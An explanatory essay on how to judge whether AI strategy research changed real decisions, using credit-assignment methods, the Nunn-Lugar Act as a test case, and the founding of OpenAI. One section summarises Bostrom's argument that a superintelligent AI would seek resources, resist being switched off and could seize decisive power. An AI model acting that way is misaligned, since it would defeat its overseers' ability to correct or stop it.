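# AI strategy research that changed real decisions, and how to judge its influence

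## What strategy research is and what counts as changing a decision

AI strategy research is the study of which goals and actions concerning artificial intelligence are worth pursuing. It differs from the technical work of building or testing AI systems. A strategy researcher might ask how soon AI could transform the economy, whether slower development would make the world safer, or which countries could slow it down. Experiments can settle few of these questions, so funders and researchers often defend the research by pointing to decisions that governments, companies and donors would have made differently without it.

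*Macrostrategy research*, a career guide from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, offers a typical defence of the field. The first reason it gives for entering the field is a "track record of influence". One of its examples is the idea that AI systems might deserve moral consideration, which the researchers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pioneered and which is now on the agenda at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The guide also concedes that the topics are abstract and often point to no immediate policy.

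Some sceptics doubt that strategy research deserves credit for changing decisions. One commenter on Sam Clarke's 2022 map of the field, *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, doubted that any idea in AI governance had yet gone all the way from strategy to implementation. Jason Green-Lowe argued in *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025) that most governance research is too abstract to be much help in politics. The head of the think tank CeSIA estimated in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that US AI safety has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and guessed that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers had never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Green-Lowe and the head of CeSIA both come from advocacy groups that compete with researchers for grants, and the latter tells readers to allow for this. Their complaint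 is also mostly about where new funding should go. Green-Lowe accepts that a new field needs some abstract research but thinks this one now has enough, so the early research may still have mattered a good deal.

Other sceptics accept that the research moved somebody and doubt that the move did any good.

Much of the evidence comes from five organisations and the people who worked for them. Open Philanthropy is a large funder of AI safety and governance work that draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford University that Bostrom founded in 2005 to study humanity's largest risks and prospects. It closed in April 2024 after what it called "increasing administrative headwinds" in its last statement (quoted in Ough, *Looking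 Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*). The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began in 2017 as Allan Dafoe's programme inside FHI and left the university in 2021. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington that studies technology and national security for US policymakers. METR is a nonprofit that tests what the most advanced AI models can do on their own and how dangerous that might be.

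These organizations' accounts of one another's success are not independent. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) lists grants for FHI, for GovAI's work there and for CSET, so when the funder praises their influence, it is also evaluating its own spending. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's final report, Sandberg (2024) admits that his account is neither unbiased nor complete.

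### Broad questions and narrow ones

Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, writing for the research group Convergence, define strategy research as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". They place strategy between ethics and tactics. Ethics is about what to value, strategy is about which plan would serve those values, and tactics is about how to carry out the plan. For someone who wants to lower the risk of human extinction, how to divide effort among the dangers is a strategic question, while how to build trust between the US and Chinese governments over AI is a tactical one.

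Macrostrategy is the broadest strategy research. Sandberg quotes Bostrom's definition of it as the study of how people's actions now may affect how humanity fares in the long run. Bostrom's 2003 paper on "astronomical waste", for example, starts from the premise that more good lives make a better world. The resources of the reachable universe could support an enormous number of such lives, so every year's delay in settling space looks like a huge loss. But extinction would forfeit all of those lives, while a delay would forfeit only a tiny fraction. Anyone who accepts the premise should therefore put preventing extinction ahead of settling space sooner. The argument bears on almost everything, but it is too general for an official to act on directly.

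Applied analysis is narrow research on a defined policy question. In its study of the semiconductor supply chain, CSET asked, among other things, which advanced chipmaking tools only a few countries can supply. An official can use the answer more or less as it stands, because it identifies which countries could refuse to sell which tools, and to whom.

The line between the two is less clear than these examples suggest. Clarke points out that strategy research often asks narrow questions. For example, someone may study how much computing the human brain does in order to estimate when AI will match human abilities, and that estimate affects nearly every other choice. The chip research is also hard to classify. Clarke describes CSET as doing mostly tactics and policy work but classifies its supply-chain mapping as strategy research. Whether strategy research deserves credit for restrictions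 on chip exports therefore depends partly on how that mapping is classified. It seems best to classify research by the question it answered, regardless of the researcher's larger purpose, which would make the chip mapping applied analysis.

### From an idea to a law

Clarke's map orders the work from foundational to applied. Strategy research picks goals. Tactics research devises plans for reaching them. Policy development turns a plan into a precise request that an official or a company can act on. Advocacy works out who should make the request, to whom and when. In implementation, civil servants or company staff carry out the request.

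One goal of the windfall clause, for example, which Cullen O'Keefe and others developed at FHI, is to weaken the incentive for AI developers to race each other. The plan is for a company to promise in advance to share any extraordinary profits from AI. Policy development would mean drafting terms that hold up in court, and advocacy would mean presenting them to a board when it might agree. Implementation would mean the company signing and, if it makes those profits, paying. A loophole in the drafting could make the promise worthless, however good the goal and the plan were.

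The five names therefore describe both kinds of work, in which different people specialise, and stages that an idea passes through before it changes anything outside the field. Ideas also return to earlier stages, because drafters rewrite their work based on what advocates learn in meetings.

Rozendal and colleagues warn that people who skip strategy act on untested hunches, such as "when something seems important, try to persuade influential people of that", and that in a young field such hunches are often wrong. The head of CeSIA recommends something very close to that hunch, arguing that good safety practices already exist and companies are not applying them. They disagree mainly about how much confidence the existing ideas deserve.

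Outside AI, at least one idea has gone from a research report to a law to measurable results. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force that produced, among other work, a report by Ash Carter and others on the security of more than 27,000 Soviet nuclear weapons. In Open Philanthropy's account, Carnegie's president arranged for Carter and his co-authors to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later spoke of the report's "astounding effect". After the briefing, Carter stayed to draft a bill with Senate staff, and the resulting Nunn-Lugar Act put hundreds of millions of dollars into securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

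Even in this case, it is unclear how much credit the report deserves. Carter and William Perry later wrote that the two senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme. The report may have produced the law, or sped up and shaped a law that was coming anyway, and separate tests are needed to tell which.

### What makes a decision real

The Nunn-Lugar Act is a clear example of a real decision, which here means a grant, rule, law, company policy or release that commits money, power or time. (A release is a company's choice to make an AI model available or to hold it back.) Nunn's astonishment was a change of opinion, so it doesn't count as a decision. Neither does a citation in a government document or a meeting with a minister. Any of these may lead to a decision, but many don't. They are also much easier to collect than laws and budgets, so counting them would mostly measure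 how widely a piece of research had circulated.

This rule will miss some influence. 80,000 Hours argues that macrostrategy often works through grantmakers and nonprofit founders, whose priorities later reach officials. Someone who looks only for decisions will notice the effect on officials late, if at all, but should still see the earlier effect on grantmakers, because grants are decisions.

Toby Ord's work at the United Nations is a borderline case of changing a decision. Ord, a philosopher at FHI, published *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's survival, in 2020. The UN Secretary-General's office then invited him to advise it, and he contributed to a major report that called for AI regulation, new international institutions and a laboratory to monitor long-term issues. 80,000 Hours offers this as a sign that policymakers took FHI's ideas seriously, which is fair. Officials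 spent time on the report, but it doesn't oblige anyone to regulate AI. It would become part of a real decision if the UN or a government set up and funded one of the things it called for.

The guide's other historical example falls clearly on the far side of the border. Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* warned of imminent global famine. Afterwards, President Nixon signed a law creating a commission on population growth, many Indian states made sterilisation a condition of getting water, electricity or ration cards, and China introduced its one-child policy. How much Ehrlich influenced these decisions is debatable, but they were real decisions, the fears behind them were greatly exaggerated, and people suffered as a result.

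### Transformative AI, timelines and sign uncertainty

With AI, it is harder to tell whether a changed decision did good, because the outcome that most concerns these funders has not happened yet. Open Philanthropy calls that outcome transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world's course at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition is based on impact, so the software need not think like a person. Even quite limited systems would qualify if the United States and Russia used them to automate parts of nuclear command and the systems then started a large war by mistake.

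Timelines are estimates of when transformative or human-level AI will arrive. Researchers produce them by surveying experts, by extending long-run trends in economic growth, or by working out how much computing power such a system would need and when that much will exist. Bostrom used the computing method in a 1997 paper and estimated that the hardware would be sufficient sometime between 2004 and 2024. Clarke explains that timelines matter to funders because slowly building up a large body of experts looks like a poor plan if transformative AI is close, and the whole subject probably deserves less money if it is very far off. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking gives shorter timelines as one reason for moving faster, along with an expected wave of new donations. The organisation's commitments to AI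 safety were $168 million in 2024 and are on track to pass $1 billion in 2026.

Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether reaching a goal would make the outcome better or worse; the "sign" is the plus or minus in front of the effect. Tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the chance of catastrophe, or it might favour developers in countries with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy works through what this does to a grant. Suppose that $1 million has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise achieves nothing. The expected benefit is

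0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40 units,

or one unit for every $25,000. Now keep the same chance of success but add a 20% chance of doing equally large harm:

0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 0 = 20 units.

The grant is still twice as likely to help as to hurt, but the price has doubled to $50,000 a unit, so a funder with a fixed standard may now turn it down. Uncertainty about whether work will help or hurt is common in AI governance. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Luke Muehlhauser (2021) reported that hundreds of hours of discussion with veterans of the field had revealed very little consensus on which goals would do more good than harm. A researcher can therefore get a policy enacted and still not know whether it was a good one.

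### Compute and the disputed cases

Several of the disputed decisions concern compute, the computing power that goes into training or running AI systems. Engineers count training compute in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one addition or one multiplication. FLOP is a total, like kilometres travelled, while a chip's speed is a rate in FLOP per second. Imagine a developer who runs 10,000 chips for 100 days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieves only 40% of that in practice. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the training compute comes to

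10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × (8.64 × 10⁶) × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Governments are interested in compute because chips are physical goods that officials can count, track or refuse to export. *AI governance and strategy*, a list of open research questions, spells out the assumption behind this approach, which is that access to chips is crucial for building the most advanced systems. It also acknowledges that the bottleneck may shift to better algorithms or to money, in which case controlling chips would achieve less.

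Most of the argument about influence rests on five episodes. Writers on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) made their case while founders were starting AI companies and donors were starting safety programmes. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and some researchers who had studied the subject went to work in government. Lawmakers and officials in Europe and the United States adopted compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which legal duties apply. Ajeya Cotra at Open Philanthropy produced the biological anchors timelines forecast, which uses comparisons with the brain and evolution to estimate how much compute transformative AI would need. And AI companies published responsible scaling policies that commit them to matching their safeguards to their models' dangerous capabilities.

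## How to judge whether a decision would have been different without the research

Research can come out just before a decision, and officials can even cite it, without its having changed anything. To test for a change, compare two probabilities:

counterfactual influence = P(decision with the research) − P(decision without it).

Nobody can observe the second probability, because it describes a hypothetical history that matches the real one until the research would have appeared. Without the research, another scholar might have written a similar report, or an official might have asked her own staff the same question. An estimate that ignores these substitutes will overstate the research's influence.

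Suppose a bill has a 60% chance of passing with a report and a 45% chance without it. The report's influence is the difference, 0.15, which a funder would want to know before paying for it. Once the bill has passed, a historian would want to know the chance that the report made the difference. Assuming the report never reduces support for the bill, the bill would have passed anyway in 45 of every 60 cases where it passes with the report. The report made the difference in the other 15, so the chance is 25%.

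The formula goes wrong when research changes only the date of a decision. A law that was bound to pass eventually has a probability of 1 with or without the research, so its calculated influence is zero even if the research brought the law forward by two years. Including a date in the description of the decision ("passed by the end of 1991") fixes this. The value of passing the law earlier then depends on how much good it did in the extra years, and on whether the danger would have arrived before the law otherwise passed.

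Research can also change what a decision contains. A parliament may be certain to pass some law on a subject while a report determines whom the law covers. Here the remedy is to describe the decision more exactly, but that makes influence suspiciously easy to find, because almost any adviser in the room changes some of the wording. It matters how much the new wording changed the law's effects. A more general formula covers dates and contents together by attaching a value, V(d), to every possible version and date of the decision, d:

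influence on value = Σ [P(d with the research) − P(d without it)] × V(d).

V(d) can be negative, in which case research that succeeds does harm.

### When several causes were at work

If a think tank, a senator's aide and an industry group all press for the same rule, and any two of them are enough to get it, removing any one of them would not change the outcome. Each therefore gets zero counterfactual credit, even though the rule exists only because these three pressed for it. This is called overdetermination, and the US chip export controls may be an example.

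If the rule needs all three, it fails when any one is missing, so each has a credit of 1 − 0 = 1, and the credits for a single rule sum to 3. Each could truthfully claim full credit for the rule in its annual report.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommended that donors divide credit with a formula from cooperative game theory, the study of how groups share what they produce together. To calculate a Shapley value, let the contributors arrive one at a time, note how much each adds on arrival, and average over every possible order. Three contributors can arrive in six orders. If any two suffice, whoever arrives second completes the rule, and each contributor is second in two of the six orders. If the rule needs all three, whoever arrives last completes it, and each is last in two of the six. So everyone gets a third in both cases. In symbols, contributor i among n receives

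φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs over every group of the other contributors, |S| is the number of people in the group, and v(S) is what the group would achieve alone.

Shapley values often match common sense better than simple counterfactuals do. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, so each gets no credit under a simple counterfactual but half under the Shapley value. Similarly, if ten people each release a harmful AI model, and any one release would have done all the damage, each person bears a tenth of the blame.

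Sempere's main argument is that when everyone chooses projects by counterfactual impact, they can produce less in total than if everyone used Shapley values. For example, twenty people can either join a project that is worth 100 units and needs all of them, or each work alone on something worth 10. Each person's counterfactual impact in the joint project is 100 units, so people using that measure all join it and produce 100 in total. Each person's Shapley value in the joint project is only 5, so people using Shapley values work alone and produce 200 in total.

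That argument assumes that all twenty are still deciding. If nineteen have already committed and cannot leave, the twentieth adds 100 by joining and 10 by working alone, so using the Shapley value of 5 as the value of joining would lead to the wrong choice. The equal thirds have a similar problem. A funder who stopped paying the think tank would lose nothing if any two contributors were enough, and would lose the whole rule if all three were needed, but the Shapley value is one third in both cases.

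Shapley values also depend on how one counts the contributors. In another of Sempere's examples, an Indian state vaccinates 30% of its 10 million people, and a charity that sends out reminders raises the figure to 35%. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share drops to about 45,000, although the number of people vaccinated is the same. Credit for a law would also depend on whether Congress counts as one contributor or as two senators, their aides and a committee.

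A funder choosing its next grant should therefore use the counterfactual, based on its best estimate of what everyone else will do. The Shapley value is more useful when several funders plan together, or when someone wants to add up many organisations' claims without counting the same law more than once. An evaluator studying one past decision should start with the counterfactual and, if it is zero, also check whether the other contributors could have managed without the research. Exact Shapley values can't be calculated for most real decisions, because that requires knowing what every possible group of contributors would have achieved. Three contributors form 8 groups, counting the empty one, and ten form 1,024.

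### Evidence from a single case

Researchers can't rerun a vote in Congress without a report to see whether the result changes. Political scientists who study single events use process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines it as the systematic examination of "diagnostic evidence" in the light of the investigator's hypotheses. Evidence is diagnostic when rival explanations predict it to different degrees. Collier describes four tests, which differ in whether a hypothesis must pass to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

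A *straw in the wind* neither confirms nor eliminates the hypothesis that the research changed the decision. For example, an official who attended the author's seminar may or may not have been influenced by it. A *hoop test* is one that the hypothesis must pass to remain plausible. If the research changed the decision, it must have reached someone who mattered before the decision was final. Failing this test eliminates the hypothesis, but passing it proves little, since officials receive a lot of research that they ignore. A *smoking gun* confirms the hypothesis. An example is an internal memo that cites the report as the reason for a change of plan. Most real influence leaves no such memo, so failing to find one weakens the hypothesis only somewhat. A *doubly decisive* test confirms one explanation and eliminates its rivals. Evaluators rarely find evidence that strong, according to BetterEvaluation,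 an online guide to evaluation methods.

Collier warns against taking the four categories rigidly, and in a 2019 addendum he recommends newer Bayesian tools, which treat the strength of evidence as a matter of degree. Start with a prior probability of 0.3 that the research mattered. Then suppose that the final rule repeats an unusual definition from the research. If such a match would turn up 40% of the time when research mattered and 5% of the time when it did not, it is eight times likelier in the first case, and the probability rises to

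(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.155 ≈ 0.77.

This table applies the same calculation to the four tests to show how they differ. Every row starts from 0.3, and the likelihoods are only illustrative.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the research mattered | Chance if it did not | Probability after finding it | Probability after looking and not finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
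| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Smoking gun | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

A second piece of evidence as strong as the matching definition would raise the probability from 0.77 to about 0.96, but only if the two are independent. A second witness who has read the first one's memoir adds very little. Collier's addendum credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with pointing out that rival explanations can be true together, so evidence that a lobbyist mattered does not necessarily count against the researcher's influence.

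Evaluators of aid programmes and campaigns often combine these tests with contribution analysis. They write down the steps by which a programme should have worked, look for evidence at each step, and then consider whether something else could explain the result. Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2017), in *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, applied a related method to a campaign for universal health care in Ghana, using explicit criteria for collecting evidence to make the evaluators less likely to see what they hoped to see. Befani and Mayne, in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, say that their combined procedure can raise or lower confidence that a programme had an impact, but does not measure that impact. IIED, a development research institute, also warns in its short guide *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* that the method cannot estimate a programme's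 net effect.

The 0.77 above is the probability that the research played a part, not the probability that the decision depended on it. If any two of three contributors were enough to produce the decision, a historian could find strong evidence that all three played a part, even though removing any one of them would not have changed the decision.

All these tests suit research that influenced a decision directly and visibly. The sociologist Carol Weiss argued in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979) that social science more often works by "enlightenment". Officials pick up concepts from many places over many years and come to see a problem differently, without being able to name a study that changed their minds. A hoop test on any single report would miss this influence. But claims of slow influence are hard to refute, because any decision that resembles an older idea can be attributed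 to it. Such a claim is credible only if someone can trace how the idea reached officials, for instance through students who later took government jobs or through a term that appeared in official papers only after researchers had coined it.

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argued in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011) that politics is so unpredictable that one campaign's success or failure is weak evidence of its quality, so funders should judge the skill and adaptability of advocates over the long run. This is sensible advice on choosing whom to fund, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a particular law depended on a particular report.

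### Witnesses and their interests

Memos and drafts often stay secret, so accounts of influence rest heavily on what participants remember, and interviewers mostly ask about reports that seem to have worked. Authors and funders benefit when research is seen as decisive, so they tend to overstate its effect. For example, the Carnegie Corporation paid for Ash Carter's report on Soviet nuclear weapons, and in a 2004 publication it called the report "instrumental in the development" of the Nunn-Lugar programme (excerpted in Soskis, 2013, *Nunn-Lugar Report*, a study for Open Philanthropy). In a later backgrounder, Carnegie Corporation of New York (2012) reused much of the same passage but made the stronger claim that the report "in turn led to" the Act, with no new evidence in the surrounding text.

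Officials can overstate or understate how much research influenced them. A politician who wants to be remembered for an idea will play down the scholars who supplied it. One who had already decided may praise an expert report because it makes his choice look less partisan, and may keep praising it out of friendship with its authors. Civil servants often cannot discuss what persuaded them, which hides any influence the research had.

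Testimony is stronger evidence when it goes against the witness's interest. Carter and William Perry reduced their own share of the credit by admitting that the senators already had a similar scheme, and had no obvious reason to make that up. Open Philanthropy's 2020 account of the case quotes the admission in a footnote.

Documents could correct some of these biases, but much of the primary material on the Nunn-Lugar programme is still secret in both Washington and Moscow, according to the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that publishes declassified records. The Archive's own project on the subject has the support of Nunn and the organisation he founded.

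### The Nunn-Lugar Act as a test case

Open Philanthropy uses the Nunn-Lugar Act as its example of technology governance reducing a catastrophic risk. It does not claim that the report alone produced the law, though Nunn's phrase "astounding effect" could give that impression.

Nunn was pushing for legislation before Carter briefed him. He visited Moscow after the failed coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 and came home convinced that the United States had to help secure the Soviet arsenal. He and Representative Les Aspin proposed an amendment that combined help with storing and dismantling weapons, humanitarian aid, the conversion of defence industries and housing for former missile officers. Opponents saw it as foreign aid, the White House gave it little support, and its sponsors withdrew it in mid-November. Six days later, on November 19, Carter briefed Nunn and Lugar. He repeated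 the briefing at a breakfast for 16 senators on November 21. The Senate then passed the new bill by 86 votes to 8, and President Bush signed it on December 12. Even the participants' dates are unreliable, as Carter and Perry's memoir puts the Senate vote on November 28, a day after Congress agreed to the final Act.

The failed amendment is a poor scientific "control" for the effect of the briefing, because several other things changed as well. Soskis notes that some accounts treat it as one, since the same Congress rejected one proposal and accepted a similar one within weeks, with the briefing in between. But Nunn had also gained a Republican partner in Lugar, and the bill was narrower. The *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991* limits the programme to destroying weapons, transporting and storing them safely, and establishing safeguards against their spread. Four Soviet visitors,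 including the deputy minister for atomic energy, had also come to Washington between late October and November 15 to ask for help.

Lugar later suggested that the Russian warnings had led to the Act. Congress cited Gorbachev's request for help and Bush's offer of cooperation in its formal findings, but it cited no research. That omission is only weak evidence that research had no influence, because legislators have little reason to cite a report when they can cite two presidents. A doctoral thesis by Sara Kutchesfahani goes further than Lugar and credits the Russian visitors with changing the argument from charity to national security. Soskis is unconvinced, because American researchers were already making the security argument.

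The hypothesis that the report gave Nunn the idea fails a hoop test, since he had already been pressing for a programme for months. Richard Combs, an aide who helped draft the Act, wrote that the study "reinforced" Nunn's conviction. The Commonwealth Club, a public affairs forum, nevertheless credits Carter, Perry and their Harvard and Stanford colleagues with conceiving the approach in 1990 and 1991. This may be partly right if research influenced Nunn in the slow way Weiss describes. Carnegie had funded research and meetings on avoiding nuclear war since 1983, and its president, David Hamburg, recalled that both senators sat with him, Perry and another scholar on a committee about proliferation. Some of what Nunn believed by August 1991 may have come from those meetings. Soskis found this long-term role the least well documented part of the story.

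A better hypothesis is that the briefing won over other senators. It reached them before the vote, and Nunn and Lugar described the shift as the most abrupt change of Senate opinion they had known. But if 16 senators came to the breakfast, about 70 of the 86 votes in favour came from senators who had not heard Carter there. They may have followed colleagues who had, or preferred a narrower bill with a Republican sponsor. Carter and Perry also mention bargaining at the breakfast, and admit that some supporters had motives other than the danger of loose weapons. Comparing what senators who attended and those who did not had said about Soviet aid before November 21 would be a much stronger test.

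The evidence is strongest for the content of the law. Carter's part in drafting the bill is close to conclusive evidence of some influence on the text. Soskis had not yet read Carter's report when he wrote, so he could not compare it with the Act, and he left open how large the influence was.

His overall view is that Nunn might have passed a similar bill without the report, but "almost undoubtedly not as fast". As a rough guess, that could mean a 30% chance of a similar law by the end of 1991 and an 80% chance by the end of 1992. On those numbers, there is a 70% chance that there would have been no such law by the end of 1991 without the report, but only a 20% chance that there would still have been none a year later. An account by a former member of Carter's centre implies that the report had more influence. In that account, Congress might have had nothing to put in a bill without the study,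 the scholars could not have made law without the senators' skill, and the two groups might never have met without existing relationships. If that is right, all three contributions were necessary, and the scholars, the senators and Carnegie can each say that the Act would not have passed without them.

Spending was slow, even though the Soviet Union dissolved within weeks of the signing. *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1992), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, found that most of the $400 million was not yet tied to specific projects in July 1992 and that a shortage of funds had not been a problem. A delay of several months would probably have held up little of the work on the ground. It might have harmed the talks more, since American officials had negotiated several agreements with Russia by July.

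It is easier to judge whether the Act did good, though its admirers claim too much. Blanton and Savranskaya (2016), in *Nunn-Lugar 25th Anniversary Shows Cooperative Security Worked*, published a CIA list of 3,429 strategic warheads outside Russia in 1991. They also recall that Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, warned that as many as 250 Soviet warheads could go astray. None did, and Blanton and Savranskaya give much of the credit to Nunn-Lugar. But Cheney had only calculated how many would be missing if the Soviets kept control of 99% of their stockpile. Some of the weapons would also probably have gone back without American money. According to a 1994 Russian assessment that Blanton and Savranskaya released, the warheads in Ukraine were nearing the end of their safe life and Ukraine would soon be asking Russia to take them.

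An early Cato Institute critique held that the programme had done relatively little and was paying for things like officers' housing, but the later count of dismantled weapons answers much of that. Other critics object that giving up nuclear weapons made Ukraine easier for Russia to invade, and Bill Clinton said in 2023 that he felt terrible about having persuaded Ukraine to do so. Still, an unstable new state with ageing warheads was a serious danger, and the programme cost little compared with defence budgets. It still runs, mostly in other countries and on other dangers, including biological ones.

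### Five questions for the AI cases

Few of the AI cases have a record as full as this one, but the same questions apply to them.

1. **Which decision changed?** The answer should name one particular decision and its date.
2. **By what route did the research get there?** A convincing route has named people in it, who met the researchers, used their drafts or hired them before the decision was final.
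3. **Which rival causes were at work?** These include causes that worked through the research or alongside it, as Lugar's support may have done.
4. **What would have happened otherwise?** The alternative may be no decision at all, the same decision a year later, or a similar one with different contents.
5. **Was the change good, and did it last?** A law can pass because of research and then do harm, go unenforced or disappear under the next government.

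## Arguments about superintelligence and the companies and grant programmes they inspired

If any macrostrategy work has changed a large decision about AI, it is most likely Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom set out in 2009 to write about existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-run potential. Sandberg recalls that the chapter on AI kept growing until it became its own book. Two decisions followed soon after publication. In December 2015, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI, a nonprofit research lab whose funders had committed $1 billion. Open Philanthropy then made AI risk a major priority for 2016.

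### What Bostrom argued

Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could outplan any human institution. If it also got far enough ahead of rival systems, it would have what he called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to determine the future without anyone's consent.

It might not use this power well. Bostrom held that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and that most goals give a system reasons to gather resources and to stop people switching it off. So the system could be dangerous without being conscious or wanting to harm anyone, as Effective Altruism Concepts, an online reference site, points out. Its makers might not get a second attempt, so they need to know how to control it before they build it.

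One practical conclusion is that somebody should pay for research on control now. But if the first superintelligence could be decisive, it also matters who builds it, and a reader may conclude that the wrong people are ahead and better people should overtake them. Musk and Altman set up a competitor, although Bostrom had recommended research and cooperation between developers.

Much of the argument in Bostrom's book predates it. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, says the institute's initial mission was to build safe advanced AI itself. Judging the book's influence on both decisions therefore requires separating it from the influence of the arguments Bostrom shared with Yudkowsky.

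### The founding of OpenAI

Both founders knew Bostrom's book before they acted. In August 2014 Musk recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and called the book the best thing he had seen on the topic. The claim that the book mattered therefore passes a hoop test, though a weak one, because many people read it without going on to found anything.

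The reasoning in Altman's email to Musk three months later, on May 25, 2015, is better evidence (the email is reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI" and suggested that some kind of nonprofit could hold the technology on behalf of the world.

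The book supported the premise that AI was dangerous, which people must believe before they wonder how to stop it. The other two premises, that AI was inevitable and that Google was the wrong developer, came mostly from events. Google had bought the London lab DeepMind for about $500 million early in 2014, before the book came out. Deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, was also producing results that made an ambitious new lab look feasible.

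Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in April 2026, added testimony about the founders' motives. Musk told the jury that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had called him a "speciesist". According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk also said that Google then had all the money, computers and talent for AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

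The quarrel with Page was itself about AI risk, so it is not an entirely separate explanation. Its date is uncertain. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk puts it in 2013, before the book, while the New York Times put it at a party in July 2015. If the Times is right, the quarrel came after Altman's email and cannot have prompted the plan, though it may have made Musk more determined.

Musk was accusing OpenAI of betraying a charitable purpose, so he gained from a founding story about safety with himself at the centre. He told the court that the way to keep AI from killing everyone was to keep it away from people trying to make money on it, and later acknowledged that his own company, xAI, is a for-profit, as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that what Musk cares about is "Elon Musk being on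 top", and questioned him about emails written before OpenAI's founding about whether an ordinary company would be better, as Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk implies OpenAI was his 'idea' as he stands historic trial* (2026) and PBS reported. Two weeks into the testimony, Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) had found no decisive document. But the trial was about promises and control, and the jury did not need to decide which book had frightened the founders. The 2015 email is better evidence of the book's influence than the testimony, since Altman wrote it long before the lawsuit.

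Personal rivalry was clearly part of it. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". According to two of his co-founders, he also feared that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could create an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can). Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes these messages. Fearing that a competitor will rule the world, rather than just take customers or staff, makes much more sense for someone who believes in a decisive strategic advantage, so the argument probably made the rivalry worse. It's also possible that Musk simply disliked a competitor and exaggerated his reasons.

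Some of the credit or blame belongs to Yudkowsky. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing, since Yudkowsky is among the fiercest opponents of building AGI, but the claim is consistent with the dates.

As a rough guess, Musk and Altman would still have had a 60% chance of starting a similar lab by the end of 2016 if Bostrom had never written the book. Without any of the arguments about superintelligence, including Yudkowsky's, the chance might have been 20%. In that case, somebody would probably still have funded a large independent AI lab, but it would have had less reason to be a nonprofit or to talk about humanity's survival. If these guesses are right, the arguments together were probably decisive, but the book alone probably wasn't.

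OpenAI has lasted, but its structure has changed. Its founders wanted a nonprofit so that they could be unlike Google, and they gave up much of that difference when OpenAI created a for-profit entity in March 2019. Savitt called the entity critical for buying computing power and paying top scientists to stay competitive with Google's DeepMind.

### Open Philanthropy's change of priorities

Open Philanthropy's decision is better documented, because Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation, wrote a long account of it in 2016, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He first heard the case for AI risk in 2007 from people who admired Yudkowsky. He found it interesting, but because few experts endorsed it, he assumed they had good reasons for ignoring it. In 2012 he proposed one possible reason, that future AI might work as a tool people consult rather than as an agent that pursues goals.

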